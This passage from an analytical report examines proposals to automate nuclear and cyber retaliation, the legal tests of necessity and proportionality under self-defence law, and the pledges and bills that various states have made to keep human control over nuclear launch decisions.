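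Their strongest argument is that presidents do not take part in the exercises that rehearse a nuclear attack, so a president would make the decision for the first time in a real one. Planning sessions and exercises that include the president could fix this without any automatic launch, and the manual mode could remind the president of the earlier choice. The United States has tried something similar. *Bad Idea*, a reply from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a late-1980s research project that used AI to turn intelligence on Soviet missile launchers into targeting plans. The plans would have gone to bomber crews, and the software had no authority to launch.

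Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that AI that only assisted people would relieve the time pressure "to a small degree". The case for the automatic mode therefore depends on how little time a president would have.

### Is warning time shrinking?

O'Brien (2019) argues in *Whither Skynet?* that the new Russian weapons have not changed much. A glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more time. They might not know where the vehicles would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, can threaten ports but not the headquarters of US nuclear forces in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could hit Washington with little warning, but that has been true for decades.

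O'Brien's point about flight time doesn't fully resolve the worry about glide vehicles. Because they fly lower than ballistic warheads, they stay below the horizon of ground radars for longer, which would delay the radar confirmation that American officers look for. The old danger to Washington also remains, though it is not evidence that warning time is shrinking.

A missile that arrives in six minutes is the hardest case for human control. At five times the speed of sound, it would travel roughly 550 to 600 kilometres in that time. A submarine in the Atlantic could hit Washington from that distance, but the American missile silos are further inland. The attack would therefore threaten the president before it threatened the silos, and a successor or the crew of a command aircraft could still launch the missiles unless a larger attack followed soon after.

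Automation might not be fast enough in this case either. In Blair's timeline, assessing a launch takes four minutes and firing land-based missiles takes two, so all six minutes would be used up even if the decision were instant. Software could speed up the assessment, but it couldn't respond to a stealthy missile that no sensor had detected. The system would have to wait for an explosion, as Perimeter would, and a few minutes' delay in the decision would then matter much less.

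The 2024 article relies instead on the figure of less than ten minutes for a president to decide. This matches the Congressional Research Service's estimate for an attack with existing missiles. It shows that the time is short, but not that it has become shorter.

### Can the United States afford to wait?

A slow decision is dangerous only if delay would leave the country unable to retaliate. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) quotes Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote the survey experiments, as saying that a state with a secure second strike can tolerate some delay because it can always retaliate later. Missile submarines give the United States that ability. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike comes only after the country has already been attacked.

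That is also true of Lowther and McGiffin's system. An automatic launch could save American missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it would not stop the warheads already on their way to American cities. It could limit the damage only by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired. Automation would save lives mainly by deterring the attack, and in the threshold model it adds deterrence only if the attacker thinks human retaliation is very unlikely. American submarines make that hard for an attacker to believe. Lowther and McGiffin themselves accept that a stronger second-strike force could deter a surprise attack.

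However, Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI could learn to locate submarines reliably. If it does, the United States would have a stronger reason to launch its land-based missiles early. But an automatic system would do little to protect the submarines themselves, because an enemy could sink them with torpedoes, which missile-warning sensors would not detect.

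Mobile land-based missiles would be another protection. Lowther and McGiffin object to the cost of these missiles, but their objection is hard to weigh because they don't estimate what the automatic system would cost.

### Other ways to protect the command network

Someone still has to order the surviving weapons to fire. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications, British-style letters of last resort, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He considers them all affordable, and each leaves the decision with a person.

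These measures help in different situations. Refuelling the aircraft would give a president already aboard hours more to decide, but it would not help if the president died in Washington six minutes after a launch. Letters of last resort would cover that case, but American launch orders include unlock codes, so the United States would have to store the codes aboard its submarines and accept a higher risk of unauthorised launch. A mobile command post would help in both cases, provided someone aboard had the authority to retaliate or could reach a successor who did.

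Better protection could also influence other countries. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that states with secure second-strike forces have less reason to automate retaliation, and that such forces are the most reliable protection against an adversary's automated threats.

The Nation's *The Pentagon’s Next Project* accepts that hypersonic missiles could cut the time for assessing an attack to as little as five minutes. It proposes that the United States, Russia and China limit or ban these missiles and other weapons that shorten decision time. This would address the cause of the time pressure, but Russia and China would have to agree. In his written answers for an October 2025 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead US Strategic Command, criticised China's refusal to take part in arms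 control.

### A new target and a new source of error

An automatic system would give an enemy something new to attack. O'Brien writes that before a crisis an adversary would have a strong incentive to flood American sensors with misleading data. Once fighting began, it could also destroy the sensors and cut their communications, leaving the system to rely on false and incomplete data. Lowther and McGiffin mention a computer that mastered the board game Go, but O'Brien points out that a Go player can always see every piece. He thinks people would also struggle with the confusion of war, but that a computer might do far worse.

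In 2024 Lowther and McGiffin proposed a safeguard in which several algorithms of different designs would assess the same data, and the system would call in a person unless all the algorithms agreed. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. They also note that none of the roughly three dozen US accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950 caused a nuclear explosion, which they credit to redundant safety features.

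Using algorithms with different designs protects against a programming mistake in one of them. It does much less against false data, because every algorithm would receive the same data. Judging by past false alarms, the American practice of checking satellite data against radar data is a better safeguard, and Lowther and McGiffin want to keep that redundancy.

Requiring the algorithms to agree also makes the system less automatic. Suppose each algorithm recognises 99 per cent of real attacks, independently of the others. With three algorithms, all of them would recognise about 97 per cent of attacks, and with ten, about 90 per cent. The system would refer the rest to a person, and it would refer more if the attack had damaged the sensors. If the president was already dead, the system would have to reach a living successor, so it would depend on the chain of command whose loss it was meant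 to survive.

The speed of an automatic system also leaves less time to notice a mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading helped wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off the stock market in minutes.

### How certain should the machine be?

CSIS thinks Lowther and McGiffin may be right about the problem but are wrong about the remedy. It cites a test in which Amazon's facial-recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police photographs. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80 per cent instead of the 95 per cent it recommended for police work. CSIS asks what threshold would be acceptable for nuclear weapons.

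The answer depends on what a state would lose by waiting. Suppose a mistaken launch would do harm *H*, and launching immediately in a real attack would avoid harm *B* compared with retaliating later. Launching immediately is worthwhile only if the probability that the attack is real exceeds

*H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the two harms, *B* and *H*, are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. *B* may be much smaller if submarines can retaliate hours later. If it is a thousandth of *H*, the threshold rises to about 99.9 per cent. An algorithm's confidence score is not the same as the probability that must meet this threshold.

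Evidence could settle some of the disagreement. Missile flight times, sensor performance and the chance of finding a submarine are factual questions, although governments keep much of the data secret. People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about how much risk of a mistaken launch to accept for a better chance of deterring an attack. Lowther and McGiffin answer their critics partly by pointing to this trade-off, writing that "every option presents significant risk and uncertainty", including the existing one.

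O'Brien also raises an objection about accountability, which would apply even if the system were perfectly accurate. He quotes a rule from a 1970s IBM training document that a computer should never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Under Lowther and McGiffin's design, the president would be accountable for choosing the responses and switching to automatic mode, but no person would be accountable for judging that a particular attack was real.

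### What have American commanders said?

Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the 2019 article's proposal within weeks, at a conference that September. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) quotes his answer to whether America needed a dead hand: "No. We do not." He said that nobody favoured military AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated.

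By 2025 Shanahan thought automated launch was a well-understood danger and relatively easy to prohibit. He worried more that AI in intelligence and conventional systems could influence what leaders believed during a crisis without their knowing it. He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at Strategic Command, wanted AI to help the command make decisions faster. But in October 2024 he also called for "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). In March 2025 he told senators that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Taken literally, his position rules out Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode but allows the manual one.

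Correll's written answers are less directly relevant to the proposal. He called the command network "assured, reliable, resilient, and credible", which contradicts the claim that it may be too slow. But a nominee for the job was unlikely to tell Congress in public that the network might fail. He also opposed lowering the alert level of land-based missiles. Keeping the current level preserves the option of a rapid launch and the time pressure that comes with it. He agreed that the president should be the sole authority for using nuclear weapons. That does not rule out an automatic mode, since a president could claim to have authorised the responses in advance.

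Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that at the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside modernising nuclear command and control. This could mean software that advises a president, and neither Correll nor Cotton called for software that could launch nuclear weapons in these statements.

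## Could machines strike back outside nuclear war, and would that be lawful?

Navies and armies already use machines that fire by themselves, mostly in defence. The Phalanx, a gun on American warships, tracks an approaching missile and shoots at it to protect the ship. An automatic counter-attack would instead hit the attacker, for example at a launch site, command post or computer network. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) describe current automatic systems as mostly fixed defences that limit the harm from an incoming threat. They expect machine learning to make automatic counter-attack possible in many more situations.

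Automatic defence is widely accepted partly because the machine only has to judge whether an object is a missile and whether it is about to hit, not who fired it or why. Waiting for a person can also be more dangerous. Leys points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that relying on a sailor to run the defences could doom a whole crew if many missiles arrive at once. Automatic defences can still kill by mistake, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed. A battery near a disputed border could even start a war by firing at a rival's routine air patrol.

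Some existing weapons go beyond defence. Israel's Harpy drone searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Leys imagines an armed group putting a targeting radar on the roof of a school to trick the drone into attacking first. The American CAPTOR mine releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. A similar weapon that lost contact with its commanders might attack a ship after a ceasefire.

### How an automatic cyber counter-strike would work

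The argument for speed is strongest in cyber operations, because software can do damage before a person reads the alert. An automatic counter-strike would have to detect an attack, attribute it to someone, select a target and a suitable effect, and act.

Detecting a cyber attack is the easier part. Software can look for traffic that matches known attacks, or for unusual activity. Because cyber attacks are common, developers have many real examples to learn from, unlike the designers of nuclear warning systems. Their frequency also means that false alarms need not outnumber real ones as heavily as in a nuclear system.

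A cyberattack is much harder to attribute than a ballistic missile launch, whose location satellites can detect. Attackers often work through hijacked computers in other countries, so the victim may see the last computer in the chain but not the person controlling it. Malicious code can contain clues to its origin, such as its authors' language or fragments from earlier attacks, but authors can plant false ones.

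Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system detects and answers 1,000 serious attacks a year, never raises a false alarm, and identifies the right country 98 per cent of the time. It would still strike the wrong country about 20 times a year. An analyst might identify attackers more accurately, but the reply would be delayed by several weeks.

Attackers can also exploit a predictable reply. Deeks and colleagues describe an attacker who launches an attack through critical infrastructure in a third country. The victim's system strikes back at that infrastructure, which gives the third country a reason to retaliate. The attacker could in this way start a war between two other states.

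A more limited counter-strike would disable only the computer sending the attack. That requires finding the computer but not identifying who controls it. However, the strike could disrupt a hospital if the computer also runs systems there.

### MonsterMind and current systems

The best-known account of such a programme comes from Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. In August 2014 he told *Wired* magazine about a programme called MonsterMind. According to the magazine's description, reproduced in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014), the software would watch for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign cyberattack, block the attack from entering the country, and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

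Snowden worried that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also objected that the NSA would need secret access to virtually all private communications entering the United States from abroad. The NSA declined to comment on the specifics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*.

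The public evidence for MonsterMind is thin. The Christian Science Monitor attributed the account to interviews with Snowden and described the programme as "in the works", while SecurityWeek reported that *Wired* had also reviewed some leaked documents. Neither report shows that the NSA finished the system or allowed it to strike.

Snowden also said that the NSA accidentally disabled a major Syrian internet router while trying to hack it in 2012, temporarily but severely disrupting internet access there. If so, a cyber operation can do unintended damage even when people choose the target.

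Automated cyber defence is now well established. *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper by Wilson and Donnelly, lists systems that detect intrusions, isolate infected parts of a network and repair flaws without human help. Such systems can overreact to harmless events or act on data that an attacker has corrupted. The US defence research agency DARPA has run competitions since 2016 for software that finds and fixes vulnerabilities by itself.

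Wilson and Donnelly write that fully autonomous cyber warfare between AI systems is "not a current capability", but they rely heavily on material from security companies, and a military would have good reason to keep such a system secret. They also describe attack software that changes its approach when a defence blocks it, without waiting for an operator. Most of the components therefore exist, though a reliable way to identify the attacker is still missing. No government is publicly known to have given such a system permission to strike back. American policy has not ruled out that permission, since the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons did not cover cyber systems.

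### When two machines respond to each other

Two automatic systems could escalate a conflict faster than either government could follow. Deeks and colleagues warn that two states might enter an armed conflict without either immediately knowing it. There is no documented case of this, so writers often use the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010 as an analogy.

That afternoon a large automated program was rapidly selling futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. Much of the other trading came from high-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell within fractions of a second. As prices fell, these traders passed the same contracts back and forth. In one stretch of about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say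 regulators*. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, then recovered much of the loss.

The futures exchange's automatic brake stopped trading for five seconds, and prices then steadied. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the brake had worked well but that such a short pause might not be enough in future. The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered, according to Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash*. Regulators later added a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

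The comparison with war has limits, because no one can stop two hostile states the way an exchange can stop every trader at once. Nor could anyone undo an explosion at a power station, whereas exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades afterwards (though many other bad trades stood).

The traders' software was also less aggressive than the comparison suggests. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change as prices fell. The crash shows that programs following their usual rules can contribute to a result nobody wanted, but it is weaker evidence that two programs would provoke each other. Leys gives a closer example, in which two pricing algorithms on Amazon drove the price of a book about flies to $23.7 million.

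A simple model shows how this could happen with weapons. Suppose one system replies with *a* times the force it receives, and the other with *b* times. After *n* rounds of reply and counter-reply, the force has changed by a factor of

(*ab*)ⁿ

If each system tries to match the attack but overestimates it by 10 per cent, *a* and *b* are both 1.1. The force then grows by 21 per cent a round and reaches about 300 times its original level after 30 rounds, which takes half a minute at one round a second. If one side replies with 80 per cent of the force it thinks it received, *ab* falls to about 0.97 and the exchange dies down. A real exchange would probably run out of prepared attacks before 30 rounds, but a few rounds could be enough to start a war.

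Deeks and colleagues similarly recommend that any automatic cyber counter-attack have the smallest effect needed to halt the attack until a person can evaluate the situation, and that the system sound an alarm to alert that person.

### What self-defence requires

The UN Charter bans states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Customary international law, which comes from the accepted practice of states, adds that force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate.

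Not every use of force is an armed attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice accepted that mining a single warship might be one, but not that the mining of an American frigate justified the US strikes on Iranian platforms. A claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia decided in 2005 that border clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even if soldiers died. Most hacking steals data or disrupts services, so it probably would not count as an armed attack either. A state may answer lesser violations with countermeasures, which are acts against the responsible state that would otherwise be unlawful but do not involve force. An automatic system would have to tell these cases apart before choosing a response.

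Force is necessary only if peaceful means would not be enough, and the state may use no more of it than it needs. If a system can end a cyber attack by disconnecting from the network, a counter-strike is hard to defend as necessary. But disconnecting can also do harm, for instance if the network controls a power grid.

Lawyers disagree about how to measure proportionality. Deeks and colleagues compare the reply with what is needed to defeat the attack or remove the threat. Leys, following the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, compares the force used by each side and the resulting casualties and damage. If only shutting down a large data centre would stop a small but persistent attack, the first approach might allow it and the second might not. Both approaches limit the reply. In a 2005 judgment, the International Court of Justice said that Uganda's seizure of airports and towns hundreds of kilometres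 from its border did not seem proportionate to the cross-border attacks it was answering.

States and scholars also disagree about when self-defence may begin. Many accept it shortly before an attack if the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", wording from an American diplomatic letter of 1842 about the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces had destroyed. Others think that Article 51 requires an attack to have begun. A fast machine may be most useful when there is no time to deliberate, but nobody can then check whether the attack is real.

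Retaliation after an attack has ended is harder to justify, because there is no longer an attack to stop. The state would have to show that it was preventing further attacks and not just punishing the attacker. Deeks and colleagues accept that self-defence can go beyond repelling the immediate attack, but think political and military leaders should decide on any wider response.

The table shows how much more a machine has to establish as its response moves from defence to retaliation.

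| Automatic response | What the machine must establish | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down an incoming missile | The object is a missile and is about to hit | Misidentifying an aircraft |
| Block traffic or disconnect | The traffic is hostile | Little, if the effects stay within the state's own network |
| Disable the computer sending the attack | Which computer it is and what else depends on it | It may be in a country that had no part in the attack |
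| Strike the state behind the attack | Who is responsible and whether it was an armed attack | Attribution, necessity and proportionality |

### Can a programmed judgement meet these tests?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and other supporters of autonomous weapons argue that engineers may eventually be able to program these weapons to follow the law scrupulously. The US government has taken a similar view. A machine could also compare more possible responses than a frightened officer could.

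Deeks and colleagues see several obstacles. States disagree about what necessity and proportionality mean, and a state's view can change with a new government. Programmers, usually without legal training, would have to turn these general principles into precise instructions. A learning system would also have few examples to train on, because states have recognised relatively few armed attacks since 1945. Deeks and colleagues still think software may eventually be able to estimate proportionality, because the task resembles the collateral damage estimates that militaries already make.

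The philosopher Heather Roff objects more broadly that a state using autonomous weapons for defence can never meet the requirement of proportionality. She argues that the state has less reason to stop fighting because machines do not die, and that the harm from escalation has to count against the original decision to use them. Leys replies that this is a philosophical test, and that the law does not require a state to count every foreseeable consequence of a war. His reply is convincing as a description of the law, but it doesn't remove the danger of escalation.

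Leys thinks autonomous weapons could sometimes make it easier to comply with the law. A swarm can lose a few drones without anyone dying, so he would require it to wait until it was hit before striking back, unless human lives were at risk. The swarm would then be responding to an actual attack with measurable damage. This rule would help in a border standoff, but it would not reveal who was behind a cyber attack.

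A programmed judgement can therefore most easily meet the legal tests when the answer depends on a few measurable facts, such as the speed and direction of a missile. The lawfulness of a counter-attack also depends on facts that someone approving a rule months earlier cannot know, including who was responsible and whether a warning would have been enough.

Even a state that doesn't know who attacked it may claim a right to respond. Deeks and colleagues imagine software on servers in one country causing deadly explosions in another. The country hosting the servers denies responsibility but refuses to shut them down. The victim state might claim a right to destroy the server farm with a missile. The United States and Britain already justify some strikes on armed groups in other countries without holding those countries responsible for the groups' attacks, but in those cases they have identified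 the group.

### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Deeks and colleagues hold that a state is responsible for its algorithms just as it is for its soldiers and officials. It cannot escape responsibility by saying it could not predict what the software would do.

Lawyers disagree more about whether an honest mistake breaks the law. In *Oil Platforms*, the court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". Leys concludes that a state acting in mistaken self-defence has no valid claim of self-defence, however reasonable its belief. On this view, a state whose system is right 99 times out of 100 would still break the law the other time. Some scholars leave more room for the state's own judgement. Deeks and colleagues write that a state might not be legally responsible for an algorithm's mistake, just as it might not be for a person's, if it had taken proper care. This standard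 of care fits the duty to test and supervise software better than the ban on force.

A state could also argue that the strike was not its own act because hackers had caused it. Leys notes that such excuses can be useful, because both governments may prefer to blame a technical fault and avoid a war. But a state that intended the strike could make the same excuse. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes a system of "war torts", under which a state would pay compensation for harm done by its autonomous weapons without having to accept moral blame.

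Criminal responsibility is a separate problem, because war crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. A commander could still be accountable for using a weapon without reasonable grounds to think it would comply with the law. Wilson and Donnelly therefore go too far in arguing that assigning responsibility becomes impossible when an algorithm wrongly shuts down a hospital's power.

Leys also suggests that a machine strike no person ordered might not count as an "armed attack", so the victim would have no right to use force in reply. He relies partly on the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, which distinguished between sending armed fighters and supplying weapons. The comparison is weak, because that part of the judgment concerned weapons given to rebels, whereas an automatic launcher belongs to the state. His suggestion that courts treat small machine strikes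 like minor border clashes is more useful. The victim could then claim compensation but not strike back, which might prevent escalation.

### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that necessity and proportionality apply to nuclear weapons, but it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. Leys reads the opinion as suggesting that a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons even before an attack lands, and extends the reasoning to autonomous weapons because both kinds of weapon speed up war. But the possible exception the court left open depended on a state's survival, not on speed, and few cyber attacks or drone clashes would threaten a state's survival.

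An automatic nuclear launcher that fired at the first report of a missile would also fail this test, because a single missile might not threaten the state's survival. Many nuclear explosions followed by silence from the leadership would be stronger evidence of such a threat. Even then, the state would have to show that retaliation could still protect it, for example by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

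Deeks and colleagues say a country might need to hand a decision to an algorithm if it lost its leaders. But they wrote in 2018 that letting a computer make the final decision to go to war was still science fiction. According to Surikov, Soviet engineers had designed an automatic trigger for nuclear retaliation decades earlier.

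## What have states promised or enacted so far?

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The statements differ in wording, and none is a treaty. The United States has also written the principle into a statute, though only as a statement of policy.

The Arms Control Association, which last reviewed its list of these pledges in July 2026, reports no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to apply or enforce them.

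### The American, British and French pledge

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he suggested such a promise inside the government in mid-2021. Defense Department officials found the idea odd, asking why anyone would let AI make the decision. McGuire thinks the promise got into the Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because the officials had bigger things to worry about. The promise gave up little at the time, since nobody was planning to do what it ruled out.

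Britain published its version first, in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, which promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI. That August the United States, Britain and France, three of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the treaty. They promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" sovereign decisions on nuclear use. The American Nuclear Posture Review, released in October, used almost the same wording but specified a human "in the loop" and referred to the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

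The Trump administration has kept the pledge. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, it said the United States would retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The new sentence omits the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to", which required a person for every critical action. A lawyer could read the 2026 wording as requiring only one person somewhere in the process, although the change may only be tidier drafting.

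The same administration has loosened other limits on military AI. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In June President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. The nuclear pledge survived these changes, which suggests it has support in both parties, but a president could still withdraw it without asking Congress.

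### China

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the United States had worked for a couple of years to get this statement. He would not call it an agreement, but he counts it as a win in US-Chinese arms control that the two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting.

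A Chinese white paper of November 2025 says that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". On automated retaliation, this adds little to the 2024 statement, because a launch that happens as the weapon's owner intended is not an unauthorised action.

The Arms Control Association lists no later joint statement by the two countries.

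### Russia

In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human judgement plays "a decisive role" where nuclear weapons are concerned (in an unofficial machine translation), and that its top military and political leaders keep them under strict oversight. Older claims that Russia has made no pledge are therefore out of date. Russia had already called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" in a comment on a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution about military AI.

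The 2026 sentence describes what Russia says it already does, without specifying which step a person must take. Perimeter would fit this description if officers in the bunker made the final decision. Russia could also claim that Perimeter fits it in automatic mode, since senior leaders would have had to switch the system on. The report is therefore compatible with Khalin's statement that the modernised bunker can work automatically.

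Russia opposes using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some force, though "a decisive role" is no more precise. American policy uses a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Liang says has lacked a clear definition.

### India, Pakistan and the two states without a pledge

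India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". His wording could cover decisions other than whether to use the weapons, such as putting forces on alert, but it contains nothing about the information leaders would act on.

Pakistan's position is less direct. In its comment on the 2024 resolution, it supported "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse the principle. The NPT uses that term only for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so Pakistan may have been addressing those countries more than making a promise about its own forces. But it also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, the outcome of a 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI, which repeats the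 formula about "informing and executing". On paper, Pakistan has therefore accepted stricter wording than that in the statements listed for China, Russia or India.

The Arms Control Association has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it would be hard for Israel to make a promise about who controls them without admitting that they exist. North Korea's 2022 law threatens an automatic nuclear strike, which is the opposite of promising that a person will decide whether to launch.

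| State | Date | What it has said | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022, 2026 | Human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Policy review; NPT report |
| Britain | 2022, 2024 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Joint NPT paper; summit document |
| France | 2022, 2024, 2026 | Same as Britain | Joint NPT paper; summit document; NPT report |
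| China | 2024, 2025 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Parallel accounts of a meeting; white paper on weapons in general |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | NPT report |
| India | 2026 | Decisions "will remain under human control" | Speech |
| Pakistan | 2024 and after | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | Summit document; comment to the UN |
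| Israel | None listed | None listed | None |
| North Korea | 2022 | Automatic strike if its command system is in danger | Domestic law |

A state can sometimes legally bind itself by making a public promise. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had done so by announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. But the court relied on France's intention to be bound, and most of the statements on human control read more like descriptions of policy. A government that changed its policy would face political consequences but might not be breaking international law.

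### Deciding, informing and executing

Human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons covers only one of the four steps of retaliation. The 2022 wording also covers "informing" that decision, which includes detecting an attack and judging whether it is real, and "executing" it, which includes transmitting the order.

Suppose software combined all the sensor data and reported to a president that 300 missiles were on their way, and no officer checked the result. The president would still decide whether to retaliate, so the arrangement would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement. But it would violate the 2022 formula, because no person took part in judging whether the attack was real.

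The two wordings also differ on the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States, in which the president chooses responses in advance and a machine later selects one and launches. Under the wording that refers to "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, a government could argue that a person had made that decision months earlier. That argument fails under the 2022 formula, which also requires a person when the order is carried out.

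However, the wider formula is hard to apply literally. Infrared satellites already detect launches automatically, and detection is surely critical to informing a president. The American warning system complies only if the officers who check the data afterwards provide enough human involvement. The formula doesn't specify how much checking is enough, so an officer who approved every alarm out of habit might satisfy it. McGuire says that people sometimes misstate the American position as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be used throughout the command network, with large benefits for early warning.

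It is also unclear how far officials think the promise covers retaliation. McGuire insists that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he told ChinaTalk that once they "start flying either way", "all bets are off", and AI might be making many decisions, possibly including some about nuclear use. He was speculating about a war, not stating policy, and none of the published pledges makes an exception for a second strike. But a state might use an automated retaliation system only after the other side had fired, and if serving officials share McGuire's view, the pledges would restrain them least at that point.

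Vaddi raises a similar problem, in which a president would approve a general plan and leave autonomous weapons already in the region to find and strike the targets. He asks whether each weapon would need its own human decision. American nuclear delivery systems have no such autonomy now, but he thinks that in 30 years some people may see benefits in it.

### What American law already says

The US Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act each year to set military policy and authorise spending. Section 1638 of the act for fiscal year 2025 includes a policy statement on AI and nuclear weapons. According to the statement, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the way forces validate orders and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of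 decisions by the President".

A launcher that fired without anyone acting at that moment would be hard to reconcile with Section 1638's phrase "positive human actions in execution", so in this respect the section is stricter than the Biden-Xi statement. But its legal force is weak. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records that Congress enacted the section under the heading "Sense of Congress", which lawmakers use to express an opinion. As a statement of policy, the section guides officials but does not prohibit anything.

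The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the section, calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*). The 2022 posture review had already stated the principle, but Congress has now put it in a statute. Encode says the section still allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed a firmer rule, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. AIP lists 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors. The bill would have banned federal spending "to launch a nuclear weapon" with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. It did not become law. Judging by its statement of purpose, it targeted the launch itself, when the government would already have spent most of the money. A ban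 on developing or installing such a system would take effect much earlier.

### The 2026 bills

Senators tried again in 2026, partly because of a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Liang reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Most of the resulting bills concern autonomous weapons and surveillance, with only a line or two on nuclear launch.

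In March, U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. It would bar the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on other autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the nuclear ban.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in June, would also forbid using AI to select nuclear targets. For other sensitive uses, which could include early warning, it would require realistic tests, record-keeping and written approval from a senior official. The department would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first using such a system. The bill appears to contradict itself, because it lists nuclear targeting and launch among the uses an official could approve, and then bans both. The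 drafters may have wanted two safeguards, but a lawyer could cite the approval process to argue that the ban is not absolute.

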